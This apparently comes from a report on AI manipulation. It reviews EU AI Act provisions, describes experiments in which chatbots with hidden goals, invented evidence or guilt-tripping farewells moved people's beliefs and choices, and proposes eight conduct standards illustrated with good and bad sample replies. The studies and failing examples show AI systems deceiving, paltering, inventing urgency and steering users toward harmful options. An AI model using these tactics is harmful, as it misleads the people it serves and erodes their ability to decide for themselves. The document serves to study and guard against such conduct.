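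### What the critics wanted

The Commission's first proposal, from 2021, covered only subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. Tegan Cohen, a legal scholar, argued that this missed what makes AI systems dangerous, their ability to find and exploit individuals' weaknesses. She also doubted that anyone could clearly define which techniques are subliminal, because what a person notices depends on tiredness, age and attention. Her example is a budget airline's website that selects a paid seat for each customer and mentions in small print that they can skip this step. Customers can see the small print, but the design makes them likely to miss it.

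In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is one that affects people who aren't aware of perceiving it. Such effects are weak, if they exist at all, and tend to disappear within a tenth of a second, so a ban on these stimuli alone would prevent very little. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (2023), Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues therefore proposed a wider definition, which counts a technique as subliminal if people are likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs.

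The Commission's definition closely follows this proposal, so it is very broad. Most people who see an advert don't know how the advertiser chose its colours and music, or why it reached them that evening. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that the ban also requires distortion and harm, and that distorting behaviour means "more than simply changing it from what it would otherwise have been", because it involves reducing people's capacity to make informed decisions. This is a good answer, but it means the definition of "subliminal" does little to separate manipulation from persuasion.

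Lawmakers accepted several of the criticisms. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and that the final text also covers unintended effects and harm to groups. The Commission now counts financial harm. It also includes misdirection and is willing to consider individuals, which meets two of Tegan Cohen's objections. The airline's design would probably still escape the ban, because an unwanted seat costs only a few euros.

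She also objected that manipulating voters can damage a democracy without causing any one voter physical or psychological harm. The final text only partly solves this. The European Commission says harm to society can add to harm to individuals, but the effects on individuals must still be significant. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly says that profiling for political adverts could have a significant effect on citizens without causing them significant harm.

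*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) criticised the Parliament's draft for leaving its main terms undefined. The final Act doesn't define them either, so companies have to rely on the Commission's non-binding definitions. Franklin and colleagues proposed that an informed decision requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The Commission's description includes something close to the first three but wisely omits the fourth, because it would be circular to define manipulation in terms of informed decisions and informed decisions in terms of the absence of manipulation.

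Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover distorted preferences. A recommender system might change what someone likes today but affect what they do only years later. The Commission's definitions mention the formation of values and opinions, and the Commission says that harm need not follow immediately. But the clause requires distorted behaviour, so the ban would not apply if a chatbot made Ana feel worthless without changing what she did, even if she suffered severely.

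### New bans and enforcement

The requirement of distorted behaviour has already limited what the Act prohibits as manipulation. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission considered whether Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims suffer serious harm, but not because of any decision they made. The Commission concluded that the clause doesn't cover these systems, because they don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour.

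EU lawmakers responded with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which adds bans on certain systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. They apply even if no one's decision changed. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 5(1)(a).

Authorities were slow to enforce the original bans. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that nobody had announced any enforcement action. In May 2026, the European Commission wrote that practical experience was lacking, that countries were still choosing the responsible authorities, and that the rules on enforcement would apply only from 2 August 2026.

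The Commission reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 and selected about 30% for closer study. About two thirds of those, or roughly 760 incidents, either fell under one of the Act's bans or came close enough to need checking. That count covers all the bans, not just the one on manipulation.

The condition of significant harm is likely to be hard to apply to some fraud. The European Commission thinks Article 5(1)(a) may cover AI systems intended for scams, such as those that impersonate a family member, if the financial harm is significant enough. Suppose a system tricks 10,000 people out of €50 each, for a total of €500,000. The Commission says that the number of victims matters, but also that the effect on individuals must be significant in each case, and a loss of €50 would not be significant for many people.

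## What do experiments on persuasive AI show when people change their minds?

An authority trying to show that an AI system distorts people's decisions would probably look for a randomised trial. Researchers have run many, and in most of them AI systems changed people's minds. But a trial measures the combined effect of everything that differs between its groups. If one group talks to a chatbot and the other talks to nobody, the result includes the effects of the chatbot's good arguments, its mistakes and any tricks it used.

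To find out whether manipulation made the difference, researchers can compare manipulative influence with honest influence, or choose an outcome that shows whether people were right to change their minds. They can also measure both how far people's beliefs or choices moved (an outcome measure) and what the influencer said or did, whatever its effect (a process measure).

### Do manipulative cues change more minds?

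Akbulut and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team from section 1, used both kinds of measure in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the chat or reading described below. Afterwards, they also had a chance to act on their view, for example by signing a petition, investing part of their bonus payment or spending some of it on a trial of the supplement.

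In between, about a third of the participants received each of these:

- a chat with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues
- a chat with the same model, which had a covert goal but no instructions to use the cues, and which the researchers had told not to invent information or deceive anyone
- a set of cards with short arguments, slanted towards one side.

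A manipulative cue is a feature of a message that evaluators count as a sign of manipulation. The researchers looked for eight, including appeals to guilt, exaggerated dangers, false urgency and blaming an out-group. In the conversations about public policy, a second language model found at least one cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

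If the cues had caused most of the persuasion, the first group should have changed far more than the second. In the table, "Switched sides" is the share who crossed to the side the model or the cards favoured, among people who began on the other side. "Firmer view" is the share who moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, among people who began neutral or already in agreement.

| | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Slanted cards | Significant difference between the AI groups? |
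|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% | No |
| Policy: firmer view | 56% | 55% | 47% | No |
| Finance: switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% | No |
| Finance: firmer view | 49% | 42% | 17% | Yes |
| Health: switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% | Yes |
| Health: firmer view | 59% | 50% | 58% | Yes |

The two AI groups also did not differ significantly in any of the six comparisons of what people did afterwards, such as signing the petition. In total, three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. Participants who discussed a policy rated both versions of the model about equally helpful, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5.

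The three exceptions are hard to interpret. In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate sometimes made the model more effective, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how many more it used in the other two. In health, the model with only a covert goal was also worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and that the cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, may have been unusually convincing.

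In the public policy results, a large rise in manipulative cues didn't bring a similar rise in changed minds, though the difference between 49% and 46% is compatible with the cues having a small effect.

Participants were more likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on people's sources of information, and less likely to do so where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of relationships they tested. Guilt appeals may have put people off, or the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

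As noted in section 1, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy. The design supports their caution, because even the model with no instructions to use cues was not a clean example of honest persuasion. It had secret instructions to push one fund, so it wasn't giving the advice people expect when they ask an investment platform's assistant which fund to choose.

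The researchers tested a version of the model whose task was simply to help someone decide, but only in simulated conversations where another AI system played the participant. This version used cues in 1.9% of replies, compared with 22.3% when the model had a covert goal and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate. The trial with real people had no such group, so it can't show how honest help compares with either kind of steering.

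Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, also found little relation between how an AI tried to influence people and how far their beliefs changed. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for everyday advice, and recorded how strongly each person agreed with a related statement before and after. They then scored the conversations with several existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion. Almost all the scores had correlations close to zero (between −0.05 and 0.04) with how far people's beliefs moved. The one exception, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a weak correlation of 0.14.

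The detectors could still be accurate, because a message can be manipulative without changing anyone's mind, as section 3 showed. Language models that tried to predict each person's new belief from the conversation text achieved correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, so the text did contain some clues about belief change, but signs of manipulation were not the most important ones.

### Steering people to right and wrong answers

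A trial can't score people's new opinions about policy as right or wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by using a quiz. Most of the 888 quiz takers chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were arguing for.

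People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. This rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, to 78.0% and 62.4%. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy from 75.3% to 83.6% when it argued for the right answer and lowered it to 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

Claude changed accuracy by 12 points in one direction and 15 in the other. The sizes alone don't show which change left people better informed, but the quiz results do because every question has a correct answer.

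The results also let us calculate the reason-sensitivity from section 4. People chose the right answer 82.4% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 44.9% of the time when Claude argued for that, a difference of 37.5 points. People working alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8%, a difference of 40.4 points. So a persuader that was equally likely to argue for either answer changed a lot of answers without making people any better at telling right from wrong.

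Liu and colleagues call arguing for the right answer "truthful" persuasion, but the word describes only the answer being argued for. A persuader who knows the right answer can still invent a source for it, like the benevolent manipulator in section 4. The rise to 82.4% therefore shows that people ended up with better answers, not that Claude treated them honestly. Arguing for the wrong answer is more clearly dishonest, because the persuader tried to make someone believe an answer it knew was wrong.

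Over the ten questions, quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, but not significantly less willing when it argued for a right one. After confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers, they followed its later suggestions 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders didn't lose influence this way. A trial with a single question would have missed the deceiver's loss of influence and the possible harm to quiz takers, who may have gone on to distrust some good advice.

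### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, talking to GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories. AI systems may have been persuasive mainly because the facts supported their arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

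Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system then argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief began at an average of 55 on a 100-point scale. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The two changes did not differ significantly in size. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued for it.

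These experiments are about as close as any experiment will probably come to the phone calls in section 2, where true and false messages changed the same number of decisions. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so the model that argued against them was usually leading people towards the truth. Its methods were not perfectly honest, because 11.8% of its factual claims in the first experiment were false, compared with 26.5% when it argued for the theories.

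No one could have identified the misleading version from participants' impressions. They rated its arguments stronger than those of the version that argued against the theory (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after using it.

The averages hide how the misleading model shifted many people's beliefs slightly, while the other model caused large shifts in fewer people. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but for only 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their belief after every message from GPT-5. About half hardly changed their belief. The rest shifted a good deal early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back. Measurements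 like these show when people changed their minds, but an invented statistic could cause an early jump just as a real one could.

### What happens when the AI has to tell the truth?

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points. But when it argued for them, belief rose by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the experiment without this instruction.

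This happened for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to support the theory, it didn't really try, and often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the earlier effect.

Requiring the model to make only true claims made it a little less persuasive when the evidence supported its position and much less persuasive when it didn't. This is the best evidence in these trials that honesty changes what an AI system can achieve. Researchers could test other systems the same way, by telling a model to be truthful and measuring which of its effects remain.

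Only 5.9% of the model's claims for the theories were now false, yet the model still increased belief in the theories. Costello and colleagues think the remaining effect came from paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot could support the theory that aircraft spray chemicals to control people's minds by mentioning that the CIA secretly experimented with mind control in the 1950s. The experiments were real, but they are not evidence about aircraft. Fact-checking each sentence would not reveal the problem, because the chatbot misleads through what the sentences suggest together and what it leaves out.

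The last experiment used four of the leading models at the time and allowed them to invent evidence. The table combines its results with those for GPT-4o. The table includes only the conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 5.9% | +4.6 |
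| GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so belief fell. Among the other models, a higher share of false claims didn't always mean a larger effect. Gemini's share was more than twice Claude's, but Gemini increased belief by 7 points less. Because the models differ in many other ways, the table can't show how an additional false claim affects belief, but it does show that the size of the effect doesn't reliably indicate how much of what people heard was false.

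Participants also drafted a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. When the models argued for it, that share rose by no more than 9 points for any model. The two kinds of conversation changed private belief by similar amounts, but arguing against the theory had a much larger effect on what people were willing to say in public. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake.

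### Correcting the record

After the misleading conversations, an AI told participants in a second conversation that the first had misled them, and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, corrections also reversed the misleading effect, but the effect of arguing against the theories remained.

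This follow-up distinguishes honest from dishonest influence better than the first shift does. Correcting false claims should weaken a belief that rests on them, but there is little to correct when the claims are accurate. Ana would still decide not to buy the car after checking the mechanic's report, but she would change her mind if she had relied on the invented crash and learned it never happened.

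The method has limits. Paltering, which misleads people with true statements, contains no false claim to correct, so someone would have to supply the missing context instead. The participants who had heard false claims also learned that the AI system had misled them, and some may have turned against the theory for that reason alone. Liars can also create a belief that happens to be true, and the full facts would then support it.

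### Persuasion by volume

So far, the most persuasive systems have mostly used facts, or statements that look like facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It compared people whom a model had tried to persuade with people who had no persuasive conversation.

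Researchers gave AI models eight strategies for persuading people, including telling stories, appealing to moral values and supplying facts and evidence. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the models information about each person, so they could tailor their arguments, added only about 0.4 points.

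The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted much of its effect. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a related experiment in which limiting how much an AI system could write reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did better. Akbulut and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper in *Nature* by Hause Lin and others, who found that AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

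Honest persuaders are supposed to supply facts and evidence, but the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When instructed to use facts, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the average conversation, models made 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims in each conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate.

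The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. In one part of the study, the researchers told a model to use made-up information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is a weak test, however, because the instruction to make things up raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones after accounting for the total number of claims. The errors could be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly.

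The comparison with people who had no persuasive conversation shows how much the models moved opinion, but not whether they did so fairly. The accuracy scores help judge fairness because they assess what the models said, but they don't establish whether the models were honest. An honest speaker can be wrong, like the mechanic in section 4 who misread a gauge. A chatbot can also be dishonest without saying anything false, by using true statements to mislead people.

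People also can't check 22 claims in a conversation that lasts nine minutes on average, so they have to take most of them on trust. Costello and colleagues argue that claims can persuade as long as they look like facts. People's opinions may move by the same amount whether a chatbot makes accurate claims and deserves this trust or makes inaccurate ones and takes advantage of it.

A large effect is evidence that a system can influence what people think, but it isn't evidence of manipulation, as the phone calls in section 2 showed. That influence is still a good reason to examine the system closely, especially since between 36% and 42% of the effect in one experiment remained a month later.

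### Advisers with hidden goals

People usually ask a chatbot for help, not for a debate. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems about money or emotions, such as choosing a product or handling a conflict. Each problem had four options. The researchers had designed one to be the best and the other three to be harmful in some way. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents:

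- a neutral agent that tried to serve the user's interests
- an agent with a hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option
- an agent with the same kind of hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

The design's strengths are that it includes something close to an honest adviser and shows whether people moved towards a good option or a bad one. The table gives the results for financial problems, and its last column adds the two kinds of switch together.

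| Agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option | All switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 60.0% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 64.0% |

People switched in 60% of cases after talking to the neutral agent and in about 65% after talking to the others, so counting only changed decisions would show little difference between the agents, even though the direction of the switches was very different. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the agent with a hidden goal), which would make the totals for those two agents almost identical.

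For emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral agent and in about 42% with each of the others. They switched to the best option in 28.2% of cases with the neutral agent and in 12% to 13% with the others.

More than a quarter of financial decisions changed for the worse after people talked to the neutral agent, although it had no hidden goal. The agent may have given some poor advice, or people may have changed their minds because they thought for longer. A fourth group that reconsidered the problem alone would have helped to separate these explanations. The problems were also hypothetical, so nobody lost any money.

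Adding psychological tactics to a hidden goal made almost no difference to people's decisions. In the public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, instructions to use manipulative cues similarly added little to the effect of a covert goal. But the agent with only a hidden goal may still have been dishonest. Some of the harmful financial options were products that did not exist, and it is hard to see how an agent could recommend one without misleading people.

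The tactics may have made the influence easier to notice. After the financial problems, 28.9% of the people who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the agent with only a hidden goal and nobody for the neutral agent. Even so, most people who talked to each agent found it helpful.

A hidden goal doesn't have to be harmful. Shen and colleagues gave some chatbots a harmful hidden goal that would benefit the company behind them, and others a hidden goal meant to benefit the user. A third group of chatbots had no hidden goal. If someone wrote that they felt lonely, for example, a chatbot with a harmful goal might encourage them to depend on it, while one with a good goal might offer real support.

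This comparison is useful because it separates the secrecy of an aim from its effect on the user. The outcome measure is less helpful. For the lonely user, it was agreement with the statement "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". People could come to agree with this because a chatbot had exploited them or because it had helped them. Beliefs changed by an average of about 16 points, ignoring direction, but we can't tell from this figure alone which of the two happened.

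### When people have already said goodbye

Researchers rarely know what a person was about to do. Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, are a partial exception because some users announce that they are leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied these farewells in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In three sets of chatbot conversations, they found that users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones.

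In a test of six popular companion apps, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for a few turns and said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with one of six emotionally manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a photo, and some described the companion physically holding the user back.

The researchers tested these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The manipulative replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye, such as writing more messages, by up to 14 times. This is strong evidence that the replies caused people to stay longer than they had intended, although a fourteenfold increase can still be a small number of messages because people usually write little after saying goodbye.

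The changed-decision test seems to work well here, since the app changed a decision the user had stated. But an honest reply can also keep someone talking. If a user said goodbye before saving a letter she had spent an hour writing, a chatbot that reminded her to save it would also delay her, and she would be grateful.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked why people stayed. Curiosity and anger at being pressured fitted the data, but enjoyment did not. Some people therefore stayed to object, and a company looking only at usage figures would have counted their complaints as engagement. In the final experiment, the tactics that kept people talking also made them feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. These effects were strongest when the replies were clingy or coercive.

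## What should an AI system do, and not do, when it influences a decision?

An AI system usually can't predict which of its replies will change a decision, so its developers have to specify how it should behave towards everyone. They do this partly in model specs, which are published documents that describe how a model should act. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists for writing them.

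The eight standards below are a proposal based on the philosophy, law and experiments in earlier sections. No developer or regulator has adopted them as a set. They all concern how the AI system behaves, so a reply can break them without changing anyone's mind, or change a decision while meeting all eight.

Suppose Ana, who is still looking for a car, asks the AI assistant on a dealer's website about a €7,000 hatchback. Each standard comes with one reply to Ana that meets it and one that fails it.

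### 1. Assert only what the system has grounds to believe

Ana asks whether the car has ever been in an accident. The dealer's records don't mention one, but nobody has inspected the bodywork. The assistant passes if it replies, "Our records show no accident, but nobody here has checked for repairs," and fails if it replies, "This car has never been in an accident."

The failing reply may well be true, but Ana can't see what it is based on, so she will take the assistant's confidence as evidence. The standard requires grounds instead of truth because an honest adviser can be wrong, like the mechanic who misread a gauge. Requiring grounds also avoids the question of whether software has beliefs. A tester can check whether the assistant had a record, a source or a calculation to support what it said.

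### 2. Do not mislead by selection

When Ana asks what the car costs to run, a good reply is, "About €110 a month for fuel and insurance. The timing belt is also due this year, and a new one costs about €600." If the assistant knows about the belt, giving only the first sentence would be a bad reply, even though that sentence is accurate.

The assistant only has to tell her the facts that would matter to this choice and that she could reasonably expect to hear. It should put the important ones first, because a reply with forty facts could hide the timing belt as effectively as leaving it out would.

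### 3. Appeal to emotion only where the facts warrant it, and in proportion

The car's rear tyres are close to the legal limit. The assistant could say, "I'd replace these before driving in heavy rain. Worn tyres take longer to stop on a wet road, and that can be dangerous." This may worry Ana a little, and it should. The assistant should not say, "Picture the phone call your mother will get if you don't take our tyre package."

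As section 2 explained, fear out of proportion to a risk misleads people about that risk even when every statement is true. An assistant that claims to be "terrified" for Ana must also meet the first standard, and it is hard to see what grounds it would have for the claim.

### 4. Use no invented urgency, guilt or threatened withdrawal, and accept a refusal

Ana turns down a €400 extended warranty. A good reply from the AI system can still mention a real deadline: "All right, I'll leave it out. You can still add it until you collect the car." A bad reply would be, "This price ends in ten minutes. I've spent an hour helping you, and I can't carry on if you won't protect yourself."

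The bad reply gives Ana three reasons to say yes, none of them about the warranty. Accepting a refusal matters more for software than for people, because a salesman eventually gets tired and stops asking, while software can continue indefinitely. The assistant may raise the warranty again if something relevant changes, for example if Ana mentions that she will drive 40,000 kilometres a year.

### 5. Do not use a weakness as a lever unconnected to the merits

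Suppose Ana has told the assistant that she lost money on her last car and no longer trusts her judgment. It could answer, "Since the last one went wrong, it may be worth paying a garage to inspect this one," or "You said yourself that you're bad at this, so let me pick the finance plan."

Both replies use something personal that she said. The first meets the standard because an inspection reduces the risk she fears. The second doesn't, because her self-doubt is no reason to think the dealer's finance plan is good. The standard therefore allows an assistant to remember what people tell it and adapt its advice, as long as the detail it uses bears on whether the option suits them.

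### 6. Be ready to state the aim and whose interest it serves

If Ana asks why the assistant keeps mentioning the dealer's loan, it should say something like, "The dealer set me up to offer it and earns a commission on it. Your bank may charge less, so it's worth comparing the yearly rates." It should not say, "I'm only here to find what's best for you."

Knowing the aim lets Ana decide how much to trust the advice. She may be too suspicious and reject a good loan, but she is entitled to make that mistake. When the aim is already obvious, an assistant only needs to answer honestly if asked. But if people would naturally assume that it works for them when it doesn't, it should tell them before they ask.

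### 7. Let the advice change when the evidence changes

Now Ana uploads a mechanic's report on the car the assistant recommended. According to the report, the gearbox is failing and will cost €1,800 to repair. The assistant passes if it says, "That changes my advice. I wouldn't pay €7,000 for it when it needs that repair," and fails if it says, "Every used car has small faults, and this is still a great choice."

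An assistant's advice should respond to relevant reasons, in the sense described in section 4. If the assistant would recommend the car whatever was in the report, Ana can't learn anything about the car from its recommendation. The advice should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. For example, it shouldn't change just because Ana sounds annoyed, since her annoyance isn't evidence about the gearbox.

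### 8. Leave the person able to check, disagree and reverse the choice

Some assistants can act as well as talk. Suppose this one can make payments from Ana's account, and she says she likes the car. An acceptable reply is, "I can reserve it with a €200 deposit, which you can get back until Friday. Here is the service history, in case you want a garage to see it first. Shall I go ahead?" The assistant should not pay the deposit without asking and then present it to her as good news.

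This standard limits the damage when the assistant has broken another standard or made a mistake. When a choice can't be undone, the assistant should say so and give the person time to decide.

### What developers now require

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around underlying values because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises these values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.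 These two values overlap with much of the first and last standards.

The previous year's version of the document (OpenAI, 2025) also included a direct commitment not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these red lines unchanged. But the commitment doesn't define manipulation, and if "targeted or scaled" modifies "manipulation", one guilt trip in one conversation may not violate it.

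OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, included a rule close to the changed-decision test. It listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours, according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Read literally, this would have discouraged an assistant from talking Ana out of buying a car with a failing gearbox. By February 2025, OpenAI was telling models to help people make their own best decisions and to avoid "steering users with an agenda". This is a better rule because it discourages pushing an agenda without discouraging every attempt to change someone's mind.

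The current version covers in more detail what a model may do when it expects someone to regret a choice. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of an angry email the user might later regret sending. The model can point out consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts they would reach. In the terms of section 4, the model may use its guess about a better-informed decision to choose what to mention, but not to replace the decision the person actually makes.

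OpenAI's disclosure rules are stronger for personal data than for commercial aims. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version of the Model Spec, models should fully and correctly answer questions about how they used remembered information. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have had a better answer without personalisation. The 2025 version of the Spec promised openness about the important rules behind the models' behaviour in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged outside developers to do the same but didn't require it. Ana would be using a dealer's product, which that promise didn't cover, so the sixth standard would give her more.

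None of the five values mentions emotional appeals. Honesty would rule out inventing a danger, and care might rule out frightening someone for no reason, but neither determines how strong a justified appeal may be. OpenAI has given some attention to emotional relationships with young users, in an August update that clarified its principles on "appropriate relational interactions for teens" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

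Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action, and thinks the two approaches have moved further apart. Each has a weakness in dealing with manipulation. A system can follow a rule against false deadlines and still rush people in some other way. A system of good character might recognise that the new method is just as bad, but a regulator or a customer would find it harder to show which requirement a particular reply had broken. The eight standards are rules with reasons, partly so that a system or a tester can apply the reason to cases the wording doesn't cover.

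Publishing a standard doesn't mean that a model meets it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Six ways of persuading, and what the standards miss

Comparing the standards with a list of known persuasion methods can reveal gaps in them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes six psychological mechanisms and the features of AI systems that contribute to each. The list is not meant to be complete.

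| Mechanism | Some features that contribute to it | Standards that apply | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, mirroring, agreeing with the user | Grounds for claims; advice that follows the evidence | Friendliness that builds trust for later use |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | A human name, simulated feelings, tone of voice | Grounds for claims | A human manner that makes no definite claim |
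| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to views or personality | No misleading selection; no use of weaknesses | Little |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Fake expertise, a false identity | Grounds for claims; stating the aim | Little |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, threats, making people doubt themselves, turning them against others | Proportionate emotion; no pressure | Cutting people off from other advice |
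| Altering how a choice appears | Defaults, decoys, framing, cherry-picking | No misleading selection; a choice that people can reverse | The arrangement of true facts |

Decoys show the last gap most clearly. Suppose the dealer offers a one-year warranty for €200 and a three-year warranty for €390, and the assistant adds a two-year warranty for €380. Hardly anyone will want the two-year warranty, but it makes the three-year one look like a bargain. All three prices are accurate and none is left out. The second standard should therefore cover how the assistant arranges information as well as what it says. The assistant should choose the options, their order and the default to help Ana compare them. Where two ways of presenting a figure would lead people to different choices, it can give both.

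Trust is harder to deal with because the fault may not lie in any single reply. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that an AI system can persuade people over a long conversation in small steps they may not notice. For example, a companion app could be kind to someone for three months and then recommend a paid upgrade. If the kindness was partly meant to make the sale, the app should be ready to say so. This means applying the sixth standard to the whole relationship.

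Human-like design raises a similar problem. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems can't have emotions or bonds, so any attempt to build rapport risks deceiving people. Readers who are less certain about that can still apply the first standard to the impressions a system creates as well as to its sentences. A system that lets people believe they are talking to a human, for instance, gives them a false belief.

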